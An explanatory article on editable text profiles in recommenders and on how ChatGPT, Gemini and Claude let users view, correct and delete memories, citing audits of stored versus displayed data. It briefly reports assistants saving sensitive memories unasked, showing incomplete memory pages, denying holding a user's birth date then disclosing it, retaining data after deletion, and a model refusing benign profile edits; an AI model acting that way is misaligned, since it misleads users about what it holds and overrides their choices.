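This study is also valuable because real people made the corrections. Leaving aside the example films, they accepted 57% of the single-tag statements in full but only 34% of the statements about pairs of tags. Replacing the rejected statements barely changed the quality of the recommendations. NDCG@5 went from 0.748 to 0.751 with popularity included and from 0.543 to 0.530 without it, and neither difference was statistically significant. Balog and colleagues suggest that their system wasted some of the feedback because it dropped rejected preferences but didn't strengthen confirmed ones.

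A profile that people recognize as their own may not predict their preferences well. *SciNUP* (2025), a paper on recommending scientific papers, cites a music study that found only a weak correlation between how representative users found a text profile and how well it worked.

### TEARS: mixing text with a learned vector

Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, built a recommender in which the balance between text and learned vector is adjustable. A language model writes a summary of up to about 200 words from at most 50 of the user's ratings. A text encoder turns the summary into a vector $z_s$, while a conventional recommender turns the ratings into a vector $z_r$. The system mixes them:

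$$z_c = \alpha z_s + (1-\alpha) z_r.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the ranking uses only the summary, and at $\alpha = 0$ it uses only the learned vector. Training pulls each user's summary vector and learned vector together so that the same decoder can turn either one, or any mixture, into a ranking. Without this alignment, rankings were less accurate and edits had less effect.

The table gives NDCG@20 for the versions that used summaries by Llama 3.1 and a conventional recommender called RecVAE.

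| System | MovieLens-1M | Netflix | Goodbooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector only (RecVAE) | 0.264 | 0.540 | 0.176 |
| Text only, trained by itself | 0.249 | 0.479 | 0.151 |
| Text only, after alignment ($\alpha = 1$) | 0.272 | 0.509 | 0.160 |
| Most accurate mixture | 0.282 | 0.544 | 0.179 |

Text by itself scored 6% lower than the learned vector on MovieLens, 11% lower on Netflix and 14% lower on Goodbooks. After alignment, text alone beat the learned vector on MovieLens but recovered only part of the loss on Netflix and Goodbooks. The best mixture beat the learned vector on all three datasets, though only slightly on Netflix and Goodbooks. The summaries may contain less information than their fluent prose suggests, since a plain count of the genres each user liked, which is also readable, outperformed text by itself on Netflix and Goodbooks.

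The Netflix and Goodbooks tests left out anyone with fewer than 100 ratings, which favours the learned vector. In a smaller test, Penaloza and colleagues gave the systems between 10 and 100 ratings from each of 78 Netflix users. Summaries helped most when there were few ratings. Using text alone worked less well as the number of ratings grew, possibly because the summaries became vaguer.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) suggests the approach also works beyond TEARS. It added an editable text profile to seven learned recommenders for clothing images, film trailers and music, and the recommenders kept most of their ranking quality.

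### What the mixture costs in control

Accuracy before an edit doesn't measure what the edit will do. Controllability is how far the output moves in the intended direction after an edit. To measure it, Penaloza and colleagues had a language model rewrite each summary to swap the user's favourite and least favourite genres. They then measured how much the newly favoured genre gained in the top 20, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gain.

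| Dataset | Most accurate $\alpha$ | Gain at $\alpha = 1$ | Gain at $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.54 | 0.614 | 0.222 |
| Netflix | 0.32 | 0.232 | 0.086 |
| Goodbooks | 0.22 | 0.275 | 0.119 |

At an even mixture, the same edit had only 36% to 43% of its full effect. On Goodbooks, the most accurate setting gives the readable summary 22% of the weight, so users would presumably have even less control. A designer who chose $\alpha$ by accuracy alone would not notice this loss of control.

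Smaller edits changed the rankings less. In one example, the language model replaced a sentence in a comedy lover's summary with themes from *It's a Wonderful Life*, and the film rose from 259th to 235th. That counts as a success in the experiment, but no user would see the difference. Penaloza and colleagues didn't test any of this with people.

### Profiles that learn from their mistakes

The strongest accuracy result for a readable profile comes from a system that Li and colleagues built at Amazon, which uses a weighted list of plain-language interests. A personal agent, meant to run on the user's own device, drafts the list from past clicks and tests it on clicks it has set aside. It then shows a language model which articles were ranked wrongly and has the model revise the list, repeating the process up to ten times.

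| System | News, AUC | News, NDCG@5 | Books, AUC | Books, NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS (learned vectors) | 67.8% | 33.1% | 60.3% | 76.7% |
| GLIMPSE (language-model recommender) | 71.7% | 41.3% | 66.6% | 83.5% |
| Weighted text profile | 76.9% | 44.5% | 69.6% | 86.6% |

Li and colleagues averaged these results over five samples of 300 users. The comparison partly disadvantaged their system, because it learned each profile from one person's history while the other two systems learned from many thousands of users. But each user had only about a dozen news articles or ten books to rank, which is much easier than searching the catalogues in TEARS. The lead on news also depended on how the agent searched for better profiles. When it always revised its best list so far, it only tied with GLIMPSE on AUC and scored lower on NDCG@5.

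Much of the accuracy comes from learned numbers that don't appear in the profile's text. On news, the refined profile reached about 77% AUC, but it never got past 60% without the learned weights. It stayed around 55% with a general embedding model instead of one trained to match interests with articles. A user could therefore read every interest in the profile and still have little idea how the system would rank new articles.

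### Asking for more and asking for less

The same researchers tested adding and deleting interests in five broad news topics. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) tested 94 film attributes, from genres to content warnings. For each attribute, they edited ten users' profiles, usually by adding a standard sentence. The system then ranked 100 films, half of which had the attribute. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a film with the attribute ranks above one without it.

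| Ranking method | After asking for more | After asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of embedding vectors | +6.4 | +4.7 |
| Language model scores each film | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| Language model that also knows which films have the attribute | +13.0 | −16.8 |

When systems used embedding vectors, requests for less of something led to more recommendations of it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes the profile more similar to films about that topic. Penaloza and colleagues found the same problem with short requests for less of a genre, and solved it by subtracting the request's vector instead of adding it. A system that matches text in this way could recommend a steakhouse to someone who wrote "I don't eat steak".

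The last row suggests that missing knowledge is another obstacle. The language model saw only each film's title and a short description, which often don't reveal whether the film contains something the user wants to avoid. Asking for fewer films in which the dog dies lowered the probability by about 0.1 points. The test also excluded 53 content warnings because the model often refused to edit the profile or misunderstood the request.

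Edits did little damage to the rest of the profile. Zhou and colleagues ranked the film each person watched next against the 50 films in its half of the list. Its average position changed by less than one place in three of four conditions. It fell by 3.4 places when the edit increased the preference for an attribute the film already had, so the system became somewhat worse at predicting which films with that attribute the person would like.

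### Comparisons in language-model assistants

The evidence for assistants is thinner. *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) used a language model to recommend items based on profiles that summarized users' reviews. Its core claim, according to *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, is that the profiles can predict as well as the full reviews or better. Penaloza and colleagues note that the method only approached the accuracy of learned vectors. Summarizing a history may therefore reduce a language model's accuracy very little, because the model doesn't use the full history very well.

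*APeB* (2026), a test of AI agents that choose items for users, supports this explanation. A trained recommender improved substantially when given a user's history, but language models gained little, and more history helped them only to a limited extent. The histories contained useful information, since the right user's history worked better than a shuffled one.

*Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that retrieving a past record that closely resembles a request can still make the answer worse, because the record repeats or contradicts others. Its method learns to choose records that make a known good answer more probable, and outperformed selection by similarity across nine tasks.

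Training on user data mostly reinforced surface associations in *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), instead of teaching models to infer preferences from evidence on an unrelated topic. For example, a model might have to infer someone's personality from a chat about sport, then choose a suitable way to comfort them after bad news. But the users were invented, and the "correct" way to comfort them came from average links between personality and coping strategies, so a real person with the same personality might want something else.

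In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, AI-written text did about as well as past choices, but it is still unclear which form is best for an assistant.

### When the hidden part outweighs the text

Most of the accurate systems are hybrids, so a user can make a correct edit and see nothing change. Suppose Maya's edited text gives fish restaurants a score of 1, but her old clicks give them −2. A simple mixture gives

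$$\alpha \cdot 1 + (1-\alpha)\cdot(-2) = 3\alpha - 2,$$

which is positive only if the text has more than two thirds of the weight. At the more accuracy-friendly settings in TEARS, she would keep getting lentils.

VARS, the memory system by Hao and colleagues, has a different kind of hidden part, a learned vector that helps decide which of the user's readable notes reach the assistant. A correct note can therefore go unused. Hao and colleagues avoid this for up to ten preferences that apply to every task, such as always answering in Chinese, by putting them directly into the prompt.

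*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system of the same name that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. Users see a plain-language list of their inferred interests and can add or suppress interests. For these edits to have a lasting effect, the system has to store them separately and keep later inferences from overwriting them. The rest of the recommender's learned state remains hidden.

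Users judged 88.5% of the displayed interests accurate, but in a separate test, the system could link only 54.4% of users' past activity to any interest it had kept. Requiring more evidence for each interest made the profiles more precise but less complete.

On the day real users added interests, they received a matching video for 79.6% of them on average. In a randomized test, removing all the components that act on added interests cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The two measures differ slightly, but together they suggest that if the system had only stored the edits and left the choice of videos to the hidden recommender, somewhat under half of the new interests would have received a matching video that day. Of the 33.5 points, 13.7 came from searching specifically for matching videos, 11.1 from reserving top positions for them and 8.7 from boosting their scores.

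Suppressing an interest was harder to evaluate. An extra step that demotes similar videos made suppressed interests reappear 11.8% less often than with the existing filter, but Guo and colleagues don't report how often those interests still reappeared.

These edits improved the recommendations on some measures but not others. Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. They also skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A recommender that learned mainly from viewing time could therefore come to give more weight to its hidden estimate than to the user's stated interests. Testers could check for this by keeping the text profile fixed and swapping in another person's click history. If the recommendations changed a lot, the readable profile would explain only a small part of them.

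## What can users of today's assistants see, correct and delete?

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each have a page of text about the user, which the user can now correct. Each can also draw on old chats and other sources that the page may not fully reflect. The products differ in how a correction affects that material, and the companies have rebuilt their memory systems so often that advice from a year ago may be wrong.

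### How ChatGPT moved from a list to a summary

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post, describes how ChatGPT's memory has changed. In April 2024, OpenAI introduced a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added items only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember an upcoming trip to Singapore. If Maya had mentioned in passing that she ate fish in Lisbon, ChatGPT probably wouldn't have saved it. Items also went stale, so a note about a July trip could still be on the list in September.

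In April 2025, OpenAI added a process it calls dreaming, which reads past chats in the background and writes memories from them without being asked. At first it supplemented the list, because it wasn't good enough to work alone. In June 2026, OpenAI released a rebuilt version as the foundation of ChatGPT's memory, along with a memory summary that users can read and correct. The new version also updates memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without such updates, in OpenAI's example, a user at home in California asks for takeaway food and gets a list of places in Singapore.

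Besides staleness and the reliance on cues, OpenAI cites the need to make its memory work for hundreds of millions of people over many years. The company says it cut the computing needed to provide dreaming to free users to about a fifth. It offered the new system first to paying users in the United States, with other countries and free users to follow.

OpenAI tested each version on prompts that require memory. In one example, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good answer recommends equipment that fits the camera the user described in an earlier chat. Other prompts test whether ChatGPT follows preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, or whether it allows for the passage of time. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* lists the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems:

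| Test | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy over time | 52.2% | 75.1% |

In a year, failures of recall and of accuracy over time fell by nearly half. Following preferences is now the weakest area, and ChatGPT still failed to do so in 28.7% of tests. That failure rate would be too high for a rule like Maya's ban on non-refundable bookings.

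These tests measure how useful the memory is, not whether users can find out what ChatGPT holds about them or whether a correction takes effect, so a system with no memory page could score 100%.

### What each ChatGPT control does

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026), ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail. Each memory control affects only some of these sources, and not every account has every control.

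| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the summary | Tells ChatGPT that a detail is wrong or outdated | Chats, files and emails |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to a detail | The original source |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that item | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Removes that conversation | Any saved memory made from it |
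| Turning off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Erases what the summary displays and stops ChatGPT from remembering more | Past chats |
| Disconnecting an app | Ends future access to it | Chats that already used its content |
| Temporary chat | Creates no memories and can ignore existing ones | Everything already stored |

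OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. If Maya doesn't find her divorce in it, she can't conclude that ChatGPT has no record of the divorce. Outside audits have tried to measure this visibility gap, the difference between what an assistant can be shown to hold about a user and what its memory page displays.

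A panel called Sources may appear below a personalized ChatGPT answer, showing old chats, saved memories or emails that contributed to it. Users can open an item or mark it as not relevant. Kay wanted something similar for Jane, who could look up the evidence behind her newspaper's profile of her film tastes. But the panel may not show every factor behind an answer. ChatGPT can also use remembered details to phrase a web search, for example by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. An error about Maya's diet could therefore exclude good restaurants before ChatGPT starts writing its answer.

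Turning memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory back on. Even while memory is off, OpenAI may still use personal context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

### One correction in four places

Suppose Maya's summary wrongly describes her as a pescatarian, someone who eats fish but not meat. Her account contains several traces of the Lisbon trip that could have led to the mistake:

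| Place | What it contains | What Maya can do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | "Maya is pescatarian" | Highlight the line and type a correction |
| Saved memory | "Enjoyed grilled sea bass in Lisbon" | Edit or delete the item |
| Old chat | A long conversation about fish restaurants and hotels | Delete the whole chat |
| Connected Gmail | A restaurant receipt for two fish dinners | Delete the email or disconnect Gmail |

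She starts with the summary and types, "I'm vegetarian at home and eat fish only when travelling." If that works, the page is now accurate, but the other three records haven't changed. All three are true, since she did enjoy the sea bass and pay for the dinners, but ChatGPT drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The next time the background process looks through Maya's chats, it may find plenty about fish and little about what she cooks at home, and write "pescatarian" again. Deleting the sources would prevent this, but she would also lose her hotel research and a receipt she might need. A better system would store her correction and give it priority over later inferences, as Meta's CLEAR does with users' edits to their interests. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how a correction ranks against later evidence. Maya could test this by asking for a weeknight dinner recipe in a new chat a few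 weeks later.

Her divorce is different because she wants ChatGPT to keep no record of it. "Don't mention this again" would at best stop ChatGPT from bringing it up. The fact would remain in its source and could still influence answers that don't mention it, such as suggestions for holidays alone. OpenAI tells users who want information fully removed to clear it everywhere it appears, including the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, library files and connected apps. If she overlooks one email from her solicitor, ChatGPT could learn of the divorce again from it. She would also have to remember every chat that mentioned it, perhaps including some about other subjects.

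### Gemini's summary and its history of changes

Google's assistant, Gemini, also began with a list of standing requests. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how users can enter requests such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes" and edit or delete them one at a time. In January 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced that users could also choose to connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini.

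Google later gave users a way to check what Gemini had learned. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* reports that users had long complained about having too little control over Gemini's memory. In November 2026, Google began to roll out a page that sorts remembered details into categories such as background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (2026) explains that users can edit the text directly, remove details and look through a history of changes. That history could be valuable in a system that rewrites its own summaries. If "eats fish when travelling" disappeared from Maya's page, she might be able to see that it used to be there.

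Officially, the page is for adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use it in English. They must also have memory and a setting called Keep Activity turned on. Keverenge could still open the page in a browser with a free account outside the country, but not in the mobile app.

Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, a guide for the technology site Android Authority, tested deleting a fact from Gemini's summary. Ellis had mentioned owning two cats in Afrikaans, and the summary recorded this in English. After Ellis typed a request to remove it, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats there were, but it retained a record that Ellis had made a cat-related change to the summary.

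This is harmless when the detail is about cats, but a note that Maya had removed something about her divorce would reveal the divorce. A history of changes helps with corrections, but it can defeat the purpose of a deletion unless the system also removes the deleted detail from the history.

Editing the summary is the simplest way to change one detail while keeping personalization on. Ellis advises users who want to remove everything to disable memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep Activity. Asking Gemini what it remembers is less reliable than checking the page, because its answers are inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

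Users can also bring in a profile from another assistant. With the tool in Google's *Make the switch*, they paste a prompt into their old assistant, which writes a summary of their preferences, and then paste that summary into Gemini. Radlinski and colleagues had hoped people could move text profiles between services this way. But the old assistant's mistakes carry over too. If Maya didn't check the summary before pasting it, she would have to correct "pescatarian" in both assistants.

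### Claude's separate topics

Anthropic, which makes Claude, moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI. It had given all users a memory, in the form of a running summary, by March 2026, according to Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory*. Anthropic later announced that it was replacing the summary with a list of separate topics, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* reported on 25 August 2026. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes each topic as a short file that the user can read, edit or delete. Claude adds to these files during a conversation rather than summarizing it afterwards.

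Before the change, the summary dropped the contents of a deleted chat within 24 hours, according to the August version of Anthropic's help page. Now, memories made from a chat remain after the user deletes it, and the user has to remove them separately, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. However, edits should last longer, because Claude no longer rewrites a summary of all the chats every day. Claude still saves topics on its own, so another conversation about fish could bring the mistake back.

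Deleting a topic doesn't delete the chat it came from. A separate setting on paid plans lets Claude search past chats, so it could still find Maya's Lisbon conversation after she deleted the topic about her diet. When it searches past chats, it links to the originals and provides an option to delete them.

Claude gives users more control over what it saves in the first place. By default it doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. Users can choose to include them, and Claude then shows a notice each time it saves one. If they later turn the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved. Claude won't save some information even if the user asks, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Divorce isn't among the subjects that Anthropic names, and Claude normally remembers the people in a user's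 life, so Maya might still have to delete any mention of the divorce herself.

Users can roughly limit where a preference applies by using projects, which are separate workspaces for related chats. In a project, Claude uses that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memory of other projects. Maya could keep her preference for short answers in a project for her job. But by default, Claude can also use project memories in chats outside projects, so she would need to turn off the "Use account memory" setting to keep the project's memory separate from those chats.

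Users can pause Claude's memory, which keeps the existing topics without using them, or reset it, which deletes them permanently. Chats during a pause never enter memory, even after the user turns it back on.

An employer that provides Claude can turn off memory for its whole organization. In August, if an organization turned memory off, Anthropic immediately deleted every member's memories. By November, according to Anthropic, the same action kept the memories but prevented members from viewing or deleting them until the organization turned memory on again.

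| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main page | One summary, or a list of saved memories in the older mode | A summary sorted into categories | A list of short topic files |
| How to correct it | Type a correction or highlight the text | Edit the text or type a request | Edit a topic or ask in a chat |
| History of changes | For saved memories, on some accounts | Yes | Not among the controls Anthropic describes |
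| How to remove one fact fully | Clear the summary, saved memories, chats, files and apps | Edit the summary, then delete chats and other sources that mention it | Delete the topic and any chats that mention it |

Anthropic tells users that they can see everything Claude remembers, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes for its summary. Users can't verify Anthropic's claim from the page alone.

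### Six platforms before the redesigns

In *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the controls of Character.ai, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Pi between November 2024 and January 2025. They went through each platform's menus as a signed-out visitor, a free user and, where possible, a paying user. To bring up the relevant controls, they typed short statements about an invented person's name, job and meetings, sometimes adding the word "remember".

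At the time, only half of the platforms had anything like an editable memory. ChatGPT and Gemini stored short statements, usually rephrased from a single message, though one statement could contain several facts. Character.ai let users pin messages for a character to remember. The others, including Claude, had no such feature.

All six companies promised in their policies that users could access, correct and delete their personal data, but their interfaces didn't always provide a way to do it. Pi had no control for deleting chat history. On Character.ai, "Remove" hid a character and its chats from the side panel without erasing them, so users could retrieve them later.

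Deleting data in one place could leave related data in another. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation left the memories made from it, and deleting a memory left the conversation. ChatGPT did display a message directing users to the settings to clear any memories from the chat. Gemini also warned users about what deleting a chat would do, but the deletion didn't affect their saved information. Opting out of model training on either platform didn't stop it from saving information for personalization.

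Users also didn't know in advance whether a message would create a memory or how the memory would be worded, so they could usually only correct it afterwards. ChatGPT's temporary chats were an exception, since they created no memories.

ChatGPT and Gemini accepted plain requests such as "forget that". These are easier than searching through menus, but Li, Wu and colleagues warn that they can give users a false sense of control. "Forget my trip to Lisbon" might mean deleting one memory, deleting the chats as well, or just not mentioning the trip. They suggest that an assistant should ask which the user means, and let users confirm or undo a memory change before it takes effect. They also propose a single page for managing stored information wherever it came from, which would have saved Maya most of her work.

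The researchers examined what the interfaces offered but did not study ordinary users or check what the companies kept on their servers. Many of the features have changed since then, and Claude's memory system is newer than the study. But ChatGPT and Claude still keep chats and memories separate enough that deleting one can leave the other.

### The dispute over saved memories

ChatGPT's new memory summary upset some of the people who had managed their old lists of saved memories most carefully. In the OpenAI community forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, the poster Deltarune argued that a summary is an interpretation and can't preserve exact details, exceptions and priorities as reliably as items the user chose to store.

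Another person in the thread had used saved memories as "a lightweight configuration layer". This user saved rules such as how ChatGPT should handle uncertainty and that it should patch drafts instead of rewriting them. When something went wrong, the user could usually find the memory responsible and fix it. The rules wouldn't fit in custom instructions, where the user had already filled the limited space.

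One poster compared saved memories to a database and the summary to a dashboard. In the poster's examples, a summary could reduce notes on someone's medication, supplements and follow-up dates to a remark about insomnia and sleep medication, and the details of a business to "the user works in jewelry". The poster also worried about facts that still matter even if they haven't come up for a long time.

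A reply in the thread signed by Mark G. said the summary was not meant to replace saved memories, but OpenAI's help page describes the two as alternative modes. Where the option is available, users can switch between the saved memories list, which OpenAI calls "legacy", and the newer system. These users can still keep exact items, but some posters wanted the list and the summary side by side.

These posts show what can go wrong, but not how common the complaints are, since people who are happy with the summary have little reason to start a thread. Some reports are hard to interpret. In *Allow Users to Edit Chat Memory Summaries*, a forum user says that none of the summary's items appeared to change after they tried its update field. The edit may have failed, but OpenAI warns that memory updates can take time, and the user wasn't sure whether the field was for corrections or questions.

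OpenAI's argument for automatic updating is strongest for people who won't maintain a list. Most facts about a person's plans expire, and few users will delete the note about their Singapore trip when they get home. The test results support this argument but don't settle the dispute. The 2025 system already combined saved memories with an early version of dreaming, so the gains in 2026 may come from a better background process rather than from dropping the list. The published scores also don't show how often the system kept a detailed instruction with all its exceptions.

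Much of the disagreement is about different kinds of information. "Maya is in Lisbon this week" should expire automatically, while "never book anything non-refundable" should keep its exact wording until she changes it, even if she doesn't travel for a year. Two posters asked for a way to pin the exact wording of some items while the system updates the rest, which would suit both kinds. Without that, Maya's custom instructions are probably the safest place for her booking rule.

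## What do outside audits find?

Researchers can check what an assistant remembers in several ways, such as asking volunteers to donate their account data, or telling an assistant about an invented person and seeing which details reappear in later responses. They can't inspect the companies' servers, so their evidence about commercial products is always partial.

### 2,050 memories from real accounts

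The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed files that 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested under this right and donated. The files log each time ChatGPT saved a memory. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants and traced each to the message that triggered it.

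ChatGPT apparently saved 96% of these memories without being asked. The researchers estimated this by searching the triggering messages for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget", which appeared in only 84 messages. This method misses requests such as "From now on, keep your answers short". The paper also lists only English terms, while 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if the search missed two requests for every one it found, ChatGPT would still have saved 88% of the memories unasked. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked.

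GPT-4o, a language model, did most of the labelling. It labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data and 7% as containing one of the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health or religion. Of the participants, 35% had a memory about their health, although OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unprompted. These figures are rough. When two of the researchers labelled 100 memories themselves, their labels matched each other's 88% of the time but the model's only 74%. The legal definition of personal data is also so broad that a strict reading would probably cover nearly every memory in an identifiable person's account.

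GPT-4o also labeled 52% of the memories as containing psychological content, though most were less intimate than that label suggests. One of its categories, desires, includes ordinary preferences and goals, so "Prefers refundable bookings" would count. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories and emotions in only 14%. Some entries were intimate, such as one recording that the user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions". The model's labels were more reliable for psychological content, matching the researchers' own 93% of the time.

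The paper also reports that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what users had said. The 84% is actually the average share of a memory's words that also appeared somewhere in the user's history. Some of this overlap means little, because a long history contains most common words. The researchers also counted earlier memories as part of the history, so one of ChatGPT's conclusions could count as support for the next. When they compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%. Word overlap also can't detect omissions. A memory containing only the word "vegetarian" would score 100% against Maya's remark that she is vegetarian but eats fish when travelling.

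A second test is more informative. GPT-4o read each memory alongside the user's history and rated how well the history supported it:

| Support in the user's history | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with the model's ratings about 94% of the time. Some memories got low ratings only because they came from uploaded files, which the model couldn't access. Others went slightly beyond what the user had said. After someone typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", which is probably true, but the person might have been making a playlist for a friend.

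Dash and colleagues also built a tool that warns users before they send a message that might create a sensitive memory. It predicts the memory and suggests less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a general question about strategies for quitting. In a test on 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewordings more private, and the researchers thought about nine in ten still led to an equally useful answer. Few people would want to edit every message this way, but the tool could help with the occasional sensitive one.

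The researchers could read the stored entries themselves instead of inferring them from ChatGPT's answers, which is an unusual strength. But the entries come from the older list of saved memories, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to the background system that OpenAI now uses. The donated files also don't show whether a memory ever changed an answer.

### Planting facts and asking for them back

In June and July 2026, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou used free accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika for their study *FORGETMENOT* (November 2026). They invented two people and gave each one values for 83 attributes, ranging from diet and home address to drug use and dates of surgery. A program then chatted with each assistant as these people. It mentioned the attributes while asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as drafting emails or planning finances, and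 never asked the assistant to remember anything.

The invented values were plausible but deliberately unusual, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult. If an assistant later named the illness, it almost certainly got it from the account and not from general knowledge. This method works less well for attributes with only a few common values, such as gender or marital status, which an assistant could guess.

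The researchers tested each account with all its memory intact, then with the chats deleted but the saved memory kept, and finally with both deleted. They measured storage in the second condition so that the assistant couldn't look up an old conversation. An attribute counted as "stored" if its value appeared at least once on the memory page, in the answer to a general question such as "What do you remember about me?", or in the answer to a question about that attribute.

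The table shows the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method revealed. The last column shows the visibility gap, which is the difference in percentage points between the attribute-specific questions and the memory page.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Attribute-specific questions | Visibility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
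| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0.0 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 21.2 |

On average, specific questions revealed about twice as many attributes as the memory page did. On ChatGPT and Claude, the general question, which most people would think of asking, revealed less than the page did.

Claude's page was incomplete even though its gap in the last column is zero. That column compares totals, and a page can list one attribute while the answers reveal another. Under the researchers' full definition, Claude had stored 26 of the 83 attributes (31.3%), but its page displayed only 21. The average gap is also larger under this definition, at about 28 points, because the five assistants had stored 48.9% of the attributes on average and displayed 20.7%.

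Some of these results describe pages that have since changed. Gemini had no memory summary to inspect during the tests. In late June, Google was preparing a way for users to review the information Gemini had about them, according to Android Authority's *Gemini 'Personal snapshot' will make it a breeze to review* (2026). The summary page arrived in November. Gemini's 30.1-point gap therefore reflects the lack of a page rather than omissions from one. Excluding Gemini, the average gap is 19 points. The ChatGPT accounts had the older list of saved memories because OpenAI offered its new summary to paying users first. Nobody has published a comparable test of either company's new page.

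The researchers also inferred what the assistants had stored from what they wrote, which can produce errors. A correct answer might be a lucky guess or come from a deleted chat that the company hadn't yet purged. A wrong answer or a refusal doesn't prove that the information is gone. Copilot denied having one user's date of birth when asked directly, then disclosed it in response to a different kind of request. Replika didn't reveal health information when asked directly but did so when a task called for it. *MemAudit* (2026), a test in which researchers can open an agent's whole memory store, found that the few entries a search returned revealed substantially less about the user than the full store did, so an assistant may hold more than questioning reveals.

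### What came back after deletion

For the deletion test, Jarin and colleagues deleted all the chats and used whatever controls each product offered for deleting memories. They waited 48 hours and asked about every attribute again. The table gives the percentage of attribute-specific questions for which the assistant's answer contained the correct value. These rates are lower than the storage figures because an attribute counted as stored even if the assistant revealed it only once in several attempts.

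| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept | Chats and memory deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | About 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0% |

Deletion worked well on Claude and Gemini. A few lucky guesses could explain Claude's remaining 0.6% disclosure rate. Gemini did slightly worse with more manipulative prompts, which obtained the right value 2.9% of the time. Deletion halved the disclosure rate on Replika and made almost no difference on Copilot. After deletion, ChatGPT still disclosed one invented user's ulcerative colitis and estrangement from their parents.

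The deletion steps that Jarin and colleagues describe don't include turning off "Reference chat history" in ChatGPT, the step that starts OpenAI's 30-day deletion period. Their test shows that information could survive in ChatGPT and Copilot for two days after a user had deleted every chat and saved memory, but not that it would survive for months. Repeating the questions after 31 days would help to settle this.

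Copilot's result may depend on the account. Jarin and colleagues also ran the tests on accounts where they had induced the assistants to store more personal information than usual, and there Copilot revealed only 1.9% after deletion. If its delete button never worked, the rate should have been high on both sets of accounts. A fault or delay affecting some accounts seems more likely, and because the tests used only two invented people, one such failure could change the result considerably.

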